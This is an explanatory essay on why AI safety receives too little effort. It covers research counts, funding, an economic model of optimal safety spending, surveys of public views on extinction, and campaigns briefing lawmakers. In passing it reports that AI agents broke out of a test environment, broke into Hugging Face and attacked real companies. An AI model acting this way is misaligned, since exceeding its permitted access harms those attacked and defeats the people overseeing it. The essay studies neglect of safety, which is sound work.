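# Why AI safety is neglected: inattention, confusion or deliberate disregard

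## What it means to neglect AI safety, and how to compare causes

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. It includes technical research, such as finding out how a model arrives at its answers, and policy work, such as drafting the tests a company must run before it releases a model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, and systems that slip out of human control) and systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market. AI safety as defined here mainly concerns the first two.

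Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The idea predates today's AI systems. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) trace it from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They think the book's publicity may have helped to attract researchers and money.

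AI safety is neglected if people put less effort into it than the size of the risk warrants. We can measure current effort by counting, but not how much effort there should be. Whether a thousand researchers are enough, for example, depends on how large the problem is. Anyone who says that the world neglects AI safety should therefore explain how they judge what would be enough. Some critics, using their own standards, deny that there is any shortfall.

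### How much safety work there is

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), the latest count of research papers, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 on. A language model sorted the papers by subject, using their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a good deal of safety work appears. The 2,328 safety papers were unevenly divided among topics, with 657 on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and nine on control (keeping a model harmless even if it is misaligned).

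Most of the growth came from outside the specialist community. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. This suggests that ordinary researchers have begun to notice the subject, though someone can write a good paper on how users trick chatbots without thinking about catastrophe.

The share of AI research devoted to safety depends heavily on the definition of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted reliability along with safety and found 1,178 such papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported an older figure from Georgetown University of about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022. The two figures differ in years and denominators as well as definitions, so they don't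 show a trend.

Headcounts are even rougher. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He listed the organisations he knew of, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. These guesses may well be too low. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went upward and inferred an undercount of 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the upward revision.

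The frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do not publish the number of their safety staff. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked them for it in early 2026 but did not get it. She then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, as she recounts in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It found 373 people in safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%. The first three companies said that the estimate was too low but again declined to give a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its main teams. A comparison of two counts gives this objection some support. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while McAleese, who included only dedicated technical teams, had counted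 40 some months earlier.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that there is no clear line between safety research and other AI research. For example, researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were on better ways of using human feedback, and none was on controlling a model that its developer cannot trust. A company can therefore do a lot of safety research and still neglect the parts that don't lead to products, improve its reputation or help it with regulators.

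Publications are a poor guide to the balance between safety and capabilities work inside a company. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, classified the titles of research posts and papers from the same three companies and found safety's share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that he had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. They also said that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety makes up a larger share of the companies' published work than of all their work.

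Computing power may be a better measure, since safety researchers cannot run large experiments without it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure covers only one company for one week. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team, but the team was gone within a year. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, which implies that its allocation depends partly on what its rivals do.

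Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged in 120 of the conference papers, while the next philanthropic funder is acknowledged in ten. It gave the $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new safety groups, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 451*).

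More money for AI safety may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since done so, but worries that a crash in AI valuations would hit nearly all the field's donors at once. On this account, safety funding rises and falls with the industry's fortunes rather than with the risk.

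Nearly all these counts predate September 2026, when attention to AI safety jumped. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and that several AI company heads then called for a slowdown. Work on AI safety may have increased too, but staff, budgets and the number of papers change more slowly than news coverage.

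### How much would be enough

The most explicit attempt to set a standard is Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Charles Jones was then an economist at Stanford; Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists him among three economists who have since left academia for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. He imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of human extinction from AI. At the best division, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. In symbols:

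s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so V is about 180. If δ is 1%, then even with η as low as 0.01 the right-hand side is 1.8%, which suggests spending close to 2% of national income on safety.

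In the full model's baseline case, extinction has a 1% probability if nobody spends anything, and the danger arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) on safety would remove half of that half. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, so the reasoning is purely selfish. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people give weight to one future generation the size of the present one.

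Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

As a rough rule, spending nothing is best when the product of three numbers is below one: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3. Someone who believes the risk is that low and accepts the rest of Jones's numbers can consistently conclude that AI safety is not neglected. Much of the disagreement over neglect is about the size of the risk, δ.

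Actual spending appears to fall far short of one per cent of American GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and a rough estimate supports him. If each of McAleese's 1,100 workers costs $1 million a year, an invented and generous figure, the total is $1.1 billion, less than 1/280 of $310 billion. This estimate leaves out the companies' computing and any staff McAleese missed, but these would have to be enormous to close the gap.

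The weakest part of the estimate is the effectiveness of spending. Jones assumes a value for how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk, and no experiment could check it. It is also doubtful that anyone could usefully spend $310 billion next year. But Jones draws on the example of Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By that analogy, slowing AI development could count as spending, as well as funding research.

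Jones's conclusion does not depend on an unusual moral theory. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that the standard cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to the far future. But Jones's recommendation is a standard for society as a whole. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would be an externality for the company that caused it, meaning that it would fall on others. The company's leaders could notice every risk, reason flawlessly about their own interests and still spend far less than Jones recommends.

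Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for investment in safety research to keep pace with advances in capability. Safety has more than kept pace when measured by conference papers, but may not have when measured by staff. McAleese found technical safety jobs growing 21% a year, and a reader of his post put growth on the capability side at 30 to 40%. Keeping pace is a low standard, since a field that starts far too small can keep pace and stay far too small. Pollsters have also asked the public what share companies should spend on safety.

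Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures resources in computing power instead of money and asks who should give it up. In his model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays the benefits of new capabilities. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers that to 51%; if it carries a 25% chance, the same move lowers it to 14%. These figures come from a calibration, not from observation. In the model, more compute for safety means less for customers or capability research, so an argument about neglect is partly an argument about who should give up compute.

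### Causes of neglect, and whose neglect it is

Suppose AI safety receives too little support by some reasonable standard, and imagine an official who has money for one new unit and does not give it to AI safety. The cause is inattention if she has never noticed the problem or thought about it. It is indifference if she knows of the problem and wishes nobody harm, but gives it little weight compared with roads and hospitals. It is confusion if she has considered the problem but dismissed or mishandled it through faulty reasoning, for instance by concluding that what has not happened yet cannot happen. It is deliberate disregard if she understands the danger well enough but knowingly sets safety aside for power, profit or status, for instance because a powerful donor would object.

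These causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. In motivated reasoning, a person adopts a belief because it is convenient, usually without realizing it, so what looks like confusion comes from self-interest. Competitive pressure, the prospect of losing market share or power by being more careful than one's rivals, can make a person who notices, understands and cares about the risk act much like someone who does not. Disagreement about the risk is not by itself a sign of confusion. Someone who has studied the evidence and puts the risk at one in a thousand may have reasoned soundly even if the estimate is wrong.

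Deliberate disregard is easily confused with deliberate misuse, which is using AI to harm or dominate others. Someone who uses a model to design a virus is part of the danger that safety work addresses, while an executive who knowingly cuts the team that would have stopped that person is part of the reason there is too little of that work. Proof that there are many malicious people would show that safety matters more, but it would not explain why others neglect it.

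The causes of neglect may also differ between groups. Researchers decide what to study, company leaders decide how to divide staff and compute, and officials decide what to fund and require. Members of the public have little direct say, but they vote, buy and complain. For some people, none of the causes so far applies, because they have noticed the problem and care about it but can't find paid work on it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who would gladly have worked on AI safety full time but could find hardly any paid posts outside universities. China has plenty of billionaires, but its charity law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and independent safety groups have almost no money.

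### The removal test

One way to compare causes is to ask, for each one, how much safety effort would rise if it alone disappeared. We call this the removal test. All the figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a person works on safety only if she notices the problem, reasons well about it, and is willing to act. The probability that she notices is 0.5. If she notices, the probability that she reasons well is 0.4, and if she does both, the probability that she is willing to act is 0.3. The chance that she works on safety is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

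We can compare the causes by removing one obstacle at a time. If everybody notices, the chance becomes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If everybody who notices reasons well, it becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If everybody who notices and reasons well is also willing, it becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Unwillingness is the largest cause by this test, because the probability of being willing, 0.3, is the lowest of the three.

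The shares of the neglect explained by inattention, confusion and unwillingness need not add up to 100%. Removing all three obstacles would raise the chance from 0.06 to 1, a gain of 0.94. Removing each one alone would produce gains of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14, which add up to 0.29, less than a third of the total. The rest of the gain comes only from removing obstacles together, since alerting someone does little good if they will then reason badly or refuse to act. The sum can also exceed 100%. If a company skimps on safety only when its leaders are unwilling and no law compels them, either changing the leaders or passing the law would end the neglect, so each cause accounts for all of it.

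The arithmetic assumes that removing one obstacle leaves the others unchanged, but often it would not. Suppose half of the people who reason badly do so because the conclusion suits them. Removing their unwillingness would also improve their reasoning, so 0.4 would become 0.7 and the chance would rise to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 instead of 0.20. However, people who have never noticed the problem may be less inclined to act than those who sought it out, in which case 0.12 is too high for a world in which everybody has noticed. "Unwilling" also covers indifference, deliberate disregard and competitive pressure, which need very different remedies. The test doesn't account for how hard each obstacle is to remove.

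Groups that make about the same effort can still give opposite answers. The last three columns of the table, which again uses invented figures, show the chance of working on safety after a single obstacle is removed.

| Group | Notices | Reasons well | Is willing | Chance now | No inattention | No confusion | No unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
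| Company leaders | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.57 |

A publicity campaign would increase this imaginary public's effort tenfold but barely change the company leaders' effort. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference. An unweighted average would also count everyone's effort equally, even though one executive can redirect more computing power than a million concerned citizens can. For the Beijing graduates, the calculation needs a fourth gate, which is whether they can get a paid post. If the probability of that is 0.1, the original 0.06 falls to 0.006, and even perfect attention, reasoning and willingness could not raise it above 0.1.

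## The view that most people have not noticed or do not care

The simplest explanation for the neglect of AI safety is that few people have looked at it. A voter worried about the rent or a minister with a full diary can neglect the subject without reasoning badly or wishing anyone harm. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted only nine papers on the subject in 2019, which fits this explanation. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to show people what they have missed.

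### Why people might not look

Studying a remote risk takes time, and the person who studies it may get little in return. Economists use the term rational inattention for when people don't gather information because the effort would outweigh the benefit to them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a voter could study AI risk for ten hours and that her actions afterward would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. If we value each life at $10 million, as American agencies do, she would gain a tenth of a cent, while all eight billion people alive would together gain $8 million. She has no selfish reason to spend the ten hours, even though the total benefit would far outweigh her effort.

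*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions a similar argument from earlier work on catastrophes: people invest too little in reducing risks because they benefit from other people's efforts whether or not they contribute. But nobody can tell how much a subject is worth studying without studying it a little. People often rely instead on how much alarm they see in newspapers and among colleagues and experts. If so, we should expect most people to ignore AI safety when there is little alarm and pay attention when there is a lot, which is roughly what happened in September 2026.

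Members of parliament have far more influence than voters but not much more time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes the offices she visited for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff. Most of the staff she met wanted to learn more about AI but often lacked the time.

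Industry gets much of officials' limited time. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counted meetings about AI at Britain's science and technology ministry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Google and its AI division, DeepMind, had 37, while everyone from outside industry had 28 combined.

People may have a limited capacity for worry, just as they have limited time. Psychologists' idea of a "finite pool of worry" is that when people grow more anxious about one danger, they grow less anxious about others, even if the others have not shrunk. Americans had many worries besides AI in 2026. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership as the country's top problem in September, 13% the cost of living, 10% immigration and 7% the war in the Middle East. Only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, a category much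 broader than AI.

These figures show that AI ranks low, but not that other worries pushed it down. Mentions of economic problems rose from 28% in July to 38% in August, but mentions of technology also rose, from under half a per cent to 1%. The rise in technology mentions is small enough that it could be chance, so it remains plausible that other worries crowd out AI, but these figures provide little evidence for it.

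Near-term problems with AI may also compete for attention with more distant ones. According to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a congressional roundtable that April turned to existential fears, but members also discussed federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data and pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Such questions could fill a lawmaker's week and leave no time for misalignment.

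Another reason specialists overlook AI safety is that it seems to be someone else's job. The world's about five million cybersecurity professionals know a good deal about determined adversaries and systems that fail in unexpected ways. But when they talk about AI security, they usually mean protecting an employer's AI tools and data, complying with regulations, or using AI to attack and defend networks. AI safety researchers often use the same phrase to mean keeping highly capable systems under human control. Cybersecurity professionals don't generally reject that concern, but their employers pay them to prevent ransomware attacks, data leaks and fines, not misalignment.

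Security professionals' experience and surroundings make it easy for them to overlook AI safety. Vendors have been selling them disappointing AI products for more than a decade, so many of them discount anything that sounds like hype. Misalignment seldom comes up on the security blogs they read or at the conferences they attend. One trainer who has them build and attack machine-learning models finds that they finish the course alarmed about AI safety, though people who sign up may be unusually open to the idea. Even those who are alarmed may see no obvious job to move into. Their employers are more likely to pay for AI security work because of a regulation or the threat of a lawsuit than an argument about extinction. Better information would therefore only partly reduce this group's neglect of AI safety.

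### How people judge human extinction

People might notice a catastrophic risk and still fail to take in its scale. Schubert and colleagues studied this using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, and the researchers then asked this group which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Anyone who thinks the second step is worse regards extinction as uniquely bad, presumably because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction.

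Parfit held that view but expected most people to disagree, and they did. Among Britons who answered the basic question, only 50 out of 213 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants answered a changed version of it. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
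|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| The long future would be far better than today | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 students. All the differences from the basic question were statistically significant except the American result on infertility, which was just short of significance.

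Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences. A short reminder of those consequences doubled the percentage of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad. This is good evidence for inattention, since many participants had apparently not thought about the future until they read the reminder. But half of the Britons who read it still did not find extinction uniquely bad, and some of them may have had considered reasons. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, Americans were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better.

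The majority's answer to the basic question doesn't show that people ignore the number of deaths. The step from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as the step from 80% to 100%, so anyone who counts only people now alive should find the first step worse. Disregard for future generations also can't explain much of the neglect of AI safety, since Jones finds that heavy spending is justified even in a baseline that leaves them out.

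*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how people respond to the number of lives. The researchers asked Americans how probable human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%, or 1.6 billion expected deaths. A second group first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, a population about 8,000 times smaller, and their median for humanity was 9.5%. Considering the city first roughly halved the threshold, but it remained very high.

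### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI's briefings come closest to a field test of the inattention view, because the group explains the risk to people with some power and then asks them to act on it. García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. She found very few up to date on AI risk, though she doesn't count how many already knew the arguments about extinction. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

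One in three signed a statement after the briefing. The signatories noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. They said superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

Support then grew faster. García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. MPs and staff had warned her early on that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". The first few signatures were the hardest to get, but once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

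The campaign had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if that rate applied to 160 separate politicians, only about 78 would have signed, so dozens of the 125 probably signed without a briefing. Lawmakers may well treat a colleague's support as a sign that a subject deserves attention.

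We can roughly apply the removal test to these figures. Suppose that 20% of parliamentarians had noticed the problem beforehand and that half of those who notice it are prepared to sign. The chance that a given parliamentarian signs is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Removing inattention alone would raise it to 0.5, while removing every other obstacle would raise it only to 0.2. Inattention would then be by far the largest obstacle to signing. But the 20% is a guess based on familiarity with AI in general, and signing a statement is a much smaller step than passing a law.

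ControlAI has since taken its briefings abroad. lgonza reports that one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and that a US team equivalent to 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports a total of more than 400 lawmakers briefed in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany, with over 30 Canadian supporters. ControlAI gives the number of briefings in the United States but not the number of supporters there.

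All these figures come from the campaign or people close to it. lgonza belongs to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and declares a potential conflict of interest. There was no comparison group, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation. Signing also takes no money and little time, and by endorsing the sentence about extinction, signatories agree only that others have given a warning. Early signatories did risk some ridicule, because only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI when the campaign began.

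Requests for legislation have had less success. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced it as a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law and often serves mainly to draw attention to an issue (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). The briefings seem to have won public support from lawmakers quickly, but that support has not yet produced a law.

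### People who know but give the risk little weight

Someone who has heard of the risk and still does nothing may be indifferent rather than inattentive. Complete indifference to human extinction is uncommon but not negligible. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys of Americans, 69% said that extinction within a century would be bad, 25% that it would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% that it would be good.

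Many more people care about extinction but care more about other things. In these surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. In the first American survey, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it, which is not far from the optimal spending in Jones's simulations, which averages 8.1% of GDP for AI alone. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

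Perhaps people give the risk little weight because it seems far away. Economists often discount future harms by a few per cent a year. At 3%, a harm 50 years away has 23% of the weight of the same harm today, but a harm ten years away still has 74%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said publicly in 2026 that he thinks there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. For anyone who believes him, distance is a weak reason to give the risk little weight.

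Improbability doesn't explain much either, because 5% is not a small probability for an event of this size. Coleman and colleagues wondered whether people don't know how to weigh small probabilities against enormous harms. They gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. Most passed the practice questions, but the training did not change how participants prioritised preventing extinction against five everyday issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. The comparison with a city of one million did not change priorities either, although it had lowered the threshold.

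Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. Participants who received no intervention averaged −0.68 in the training experiment but +0.54 in the city experiment, a much larger difference than either intervention produced. The difference is hard to interpret because the experiments used separate samples and different question orders, but it suggests that people's answers about priorities depend a good deal on what they have just been thinking about.

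The surveys don't establish why extinction ranks low. Participants may think relieving present suffering is more urgent, which is a moral view rather than an oversight. They may also believe that humanity could in principle reduce the risk but doubt that anybody knows how. An official who thinks this way about AI could know the arguments, care about the outcome and still spend the money on hospitals.

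### Widespread concern and low priority

If inattention were the main cause, the neglect should have shrunk as people noticed the risk. By late 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, and AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked real companies. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) argues that people's behaviour still hardly changed, and contrasts the polls with a London protest in February 2026, the largest yet on AI safety, which drew about 300 people.

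Defenders of the view can reply that people may believe in a risk without making it a priority. Polls on the American midterm elections support them. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac University asked voters about AI regulation on its own, nearly three-quarters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th out of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about four in ten wanted Congress to prioritise new AI laws, compared with eight in ten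 for lowering the cost of living. When Gallup let people name any problem, 1% named technology.

In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, most people likewise called preventing extinction the highest priority until they had to rank it against other things. The polls differ partly because a person can call many issues very important but usually names only one or two as the top problem. Voters who care about AI may not have AI safety in mind. WSHU reports that nearly three-quarters oppose AI data centres in their communities, with the environment, noise and energy use among their concerns.

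Low priority only partly answers the objection. AI's 44% in the Pew survey is close to gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%), and above the environment (41%). Large organisations have campaigned on those three issues for decades. An issue can rank in the middle of the list and still attract a great deal of effort if some people care about it intensely. Effort may also lag behind concern, and the polls came only weeks after the September warnings.

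The reply works less well for people in power. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon do significant harm, and that he would make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. He has made the problem a priority, at least in diplomacy. President Trump has also heard calls for international guardrails and dismissed them, and the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 warning about extinction that García Martínez shows to lawmakers. All these people would learn little from an awareness campaign, so if they neglect AI safety, it must be for some other reason.

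## The view that people reason badly about the risk

Company heads who warn of extinction and still build more capable systems may have misjudged how large the risk is or how much their precautions reduce it. Officials and researchers who have looked at the problem may also have made errors. If so, the neglect comes from confusion, and people need better arguments rather than more publicity.

The blogger Scott Alexander would call this explanation a mistake theory. In *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), he contrasts two ways of explaining bad political outcomes, a distinction he credits to a commenter. Mistake theorists see politics as medicine, where everyone wants to cure the same patient but disagrees about the treatment, so they look for the error behind a harmful policy. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups with opposed interests, so they look for the people who gain from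 the policy. Alexander preferred mistake theory, though less confidently than he once had, and thought both could be partly true.

Conflict theorists also believe that many people are mistaken. Alexander imagines a conflict theorist complaining about a paid expert whose slides persuade the public that helping the poor would set off a supervolcano. As a reader objects in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), the people who believe the slides have made a mistake, and someone could reason them out of it. An official who wrongly dismisses AI risk may have reasoned badly on her own, or she may have trusted a lobbyist who wanted to mislead her. She is confused in both cases, but in the second, someone else's deliberate disregard caused her confusion.

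### Whether developers would knowingly risk their own lives

Tamsin Leake, who heads research at the AI safety group Orthogonal, applies mistake theory to the people building AI. She argues that the future depends almost entirely on whether someone works out how to build a superintelligent AI before anyone works out how to give it the right goals. In her view, everyone dies if that happens, including the head of the company that built it. Otherwise everyone gets a utopia, which the company's head enjoys no more than anybody else. Power and money soon become worthless either way, so a developer who makes everyone's death more likely harms himself too. Leake concludes that such developers are confused, and that the task is to explain things to them rather than defeat them.

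Some readers replied that a few developers may understand the danger and gamble anyway, for power, status or ideology. Others doubted that the utopia would be equal, since whoever controlled the first well-behaved superintelligence could keep a larger share of the benefits. Some people would welcome the end of human control. The researcher Hugo de Garis, for example, has argued that humanity should make room for superior machines.

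A rough calculation shows why the prospect of dying in the catastrophe may not deter a selfish person. Suppose an executive believes that pressing ahead will add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. If she values her life at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, the added risk costs her $100,000. If she values it at $1 billion, the cost is still only $10 million, which could be much less than her shares would gain. Nearly all of the harm would fall on the other eight billion people. She could therefore take the gamble without reasoning badly.

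Leake replies to this kind of objection that people who claim to be so selfish are mostly looking for an excuse not to think about the problem. That may be true of many of them, but by saying so Leake concedes that their neglect has some cause other than a lack of information. Leake also doubts that publicity does more good than harm, because some people who learn how powerful AI could become will try to build it.

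### Five common objections

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists more than 30 objections to taking AI risk seriously. It draws partly on Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has collected the replies he hears from technical audiences. Some listeners deny the problem, while others accept it but argue against working on it or propose an instant solution.

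Alexander distinguishes easy mistakes, which a little thought would correct, from hard ones, which arise because the question is difficult. Russell's collection includes some very easy mistakes. One person argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Another argued that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. The five objections below are stronger.

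Many people have said that dangerous AI is too far away to be worth working on. The strongest form of this argument is that researchers who don't know what a future system will look like may waste effort studying the wrong thing. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found some support for this. Four of them criticised safety research, mainly past research, for being too theoretical. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he thought the best work had since become empirical.

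Yampolskiy replies that people who make this objection consider how long the danger will take to arrive but not how long the solution will take. If superintelligence is 20 years away and learning to control it takes 15, there are only five years to spare. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relied on the date alone. Those who expected later work to be more productive had a reasonable case for waiting, but that case no longer holds because researchers now have capable models to study. Forecast timelines have also shortened. Häggström (2024) notes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that a respected 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates were under ten years.

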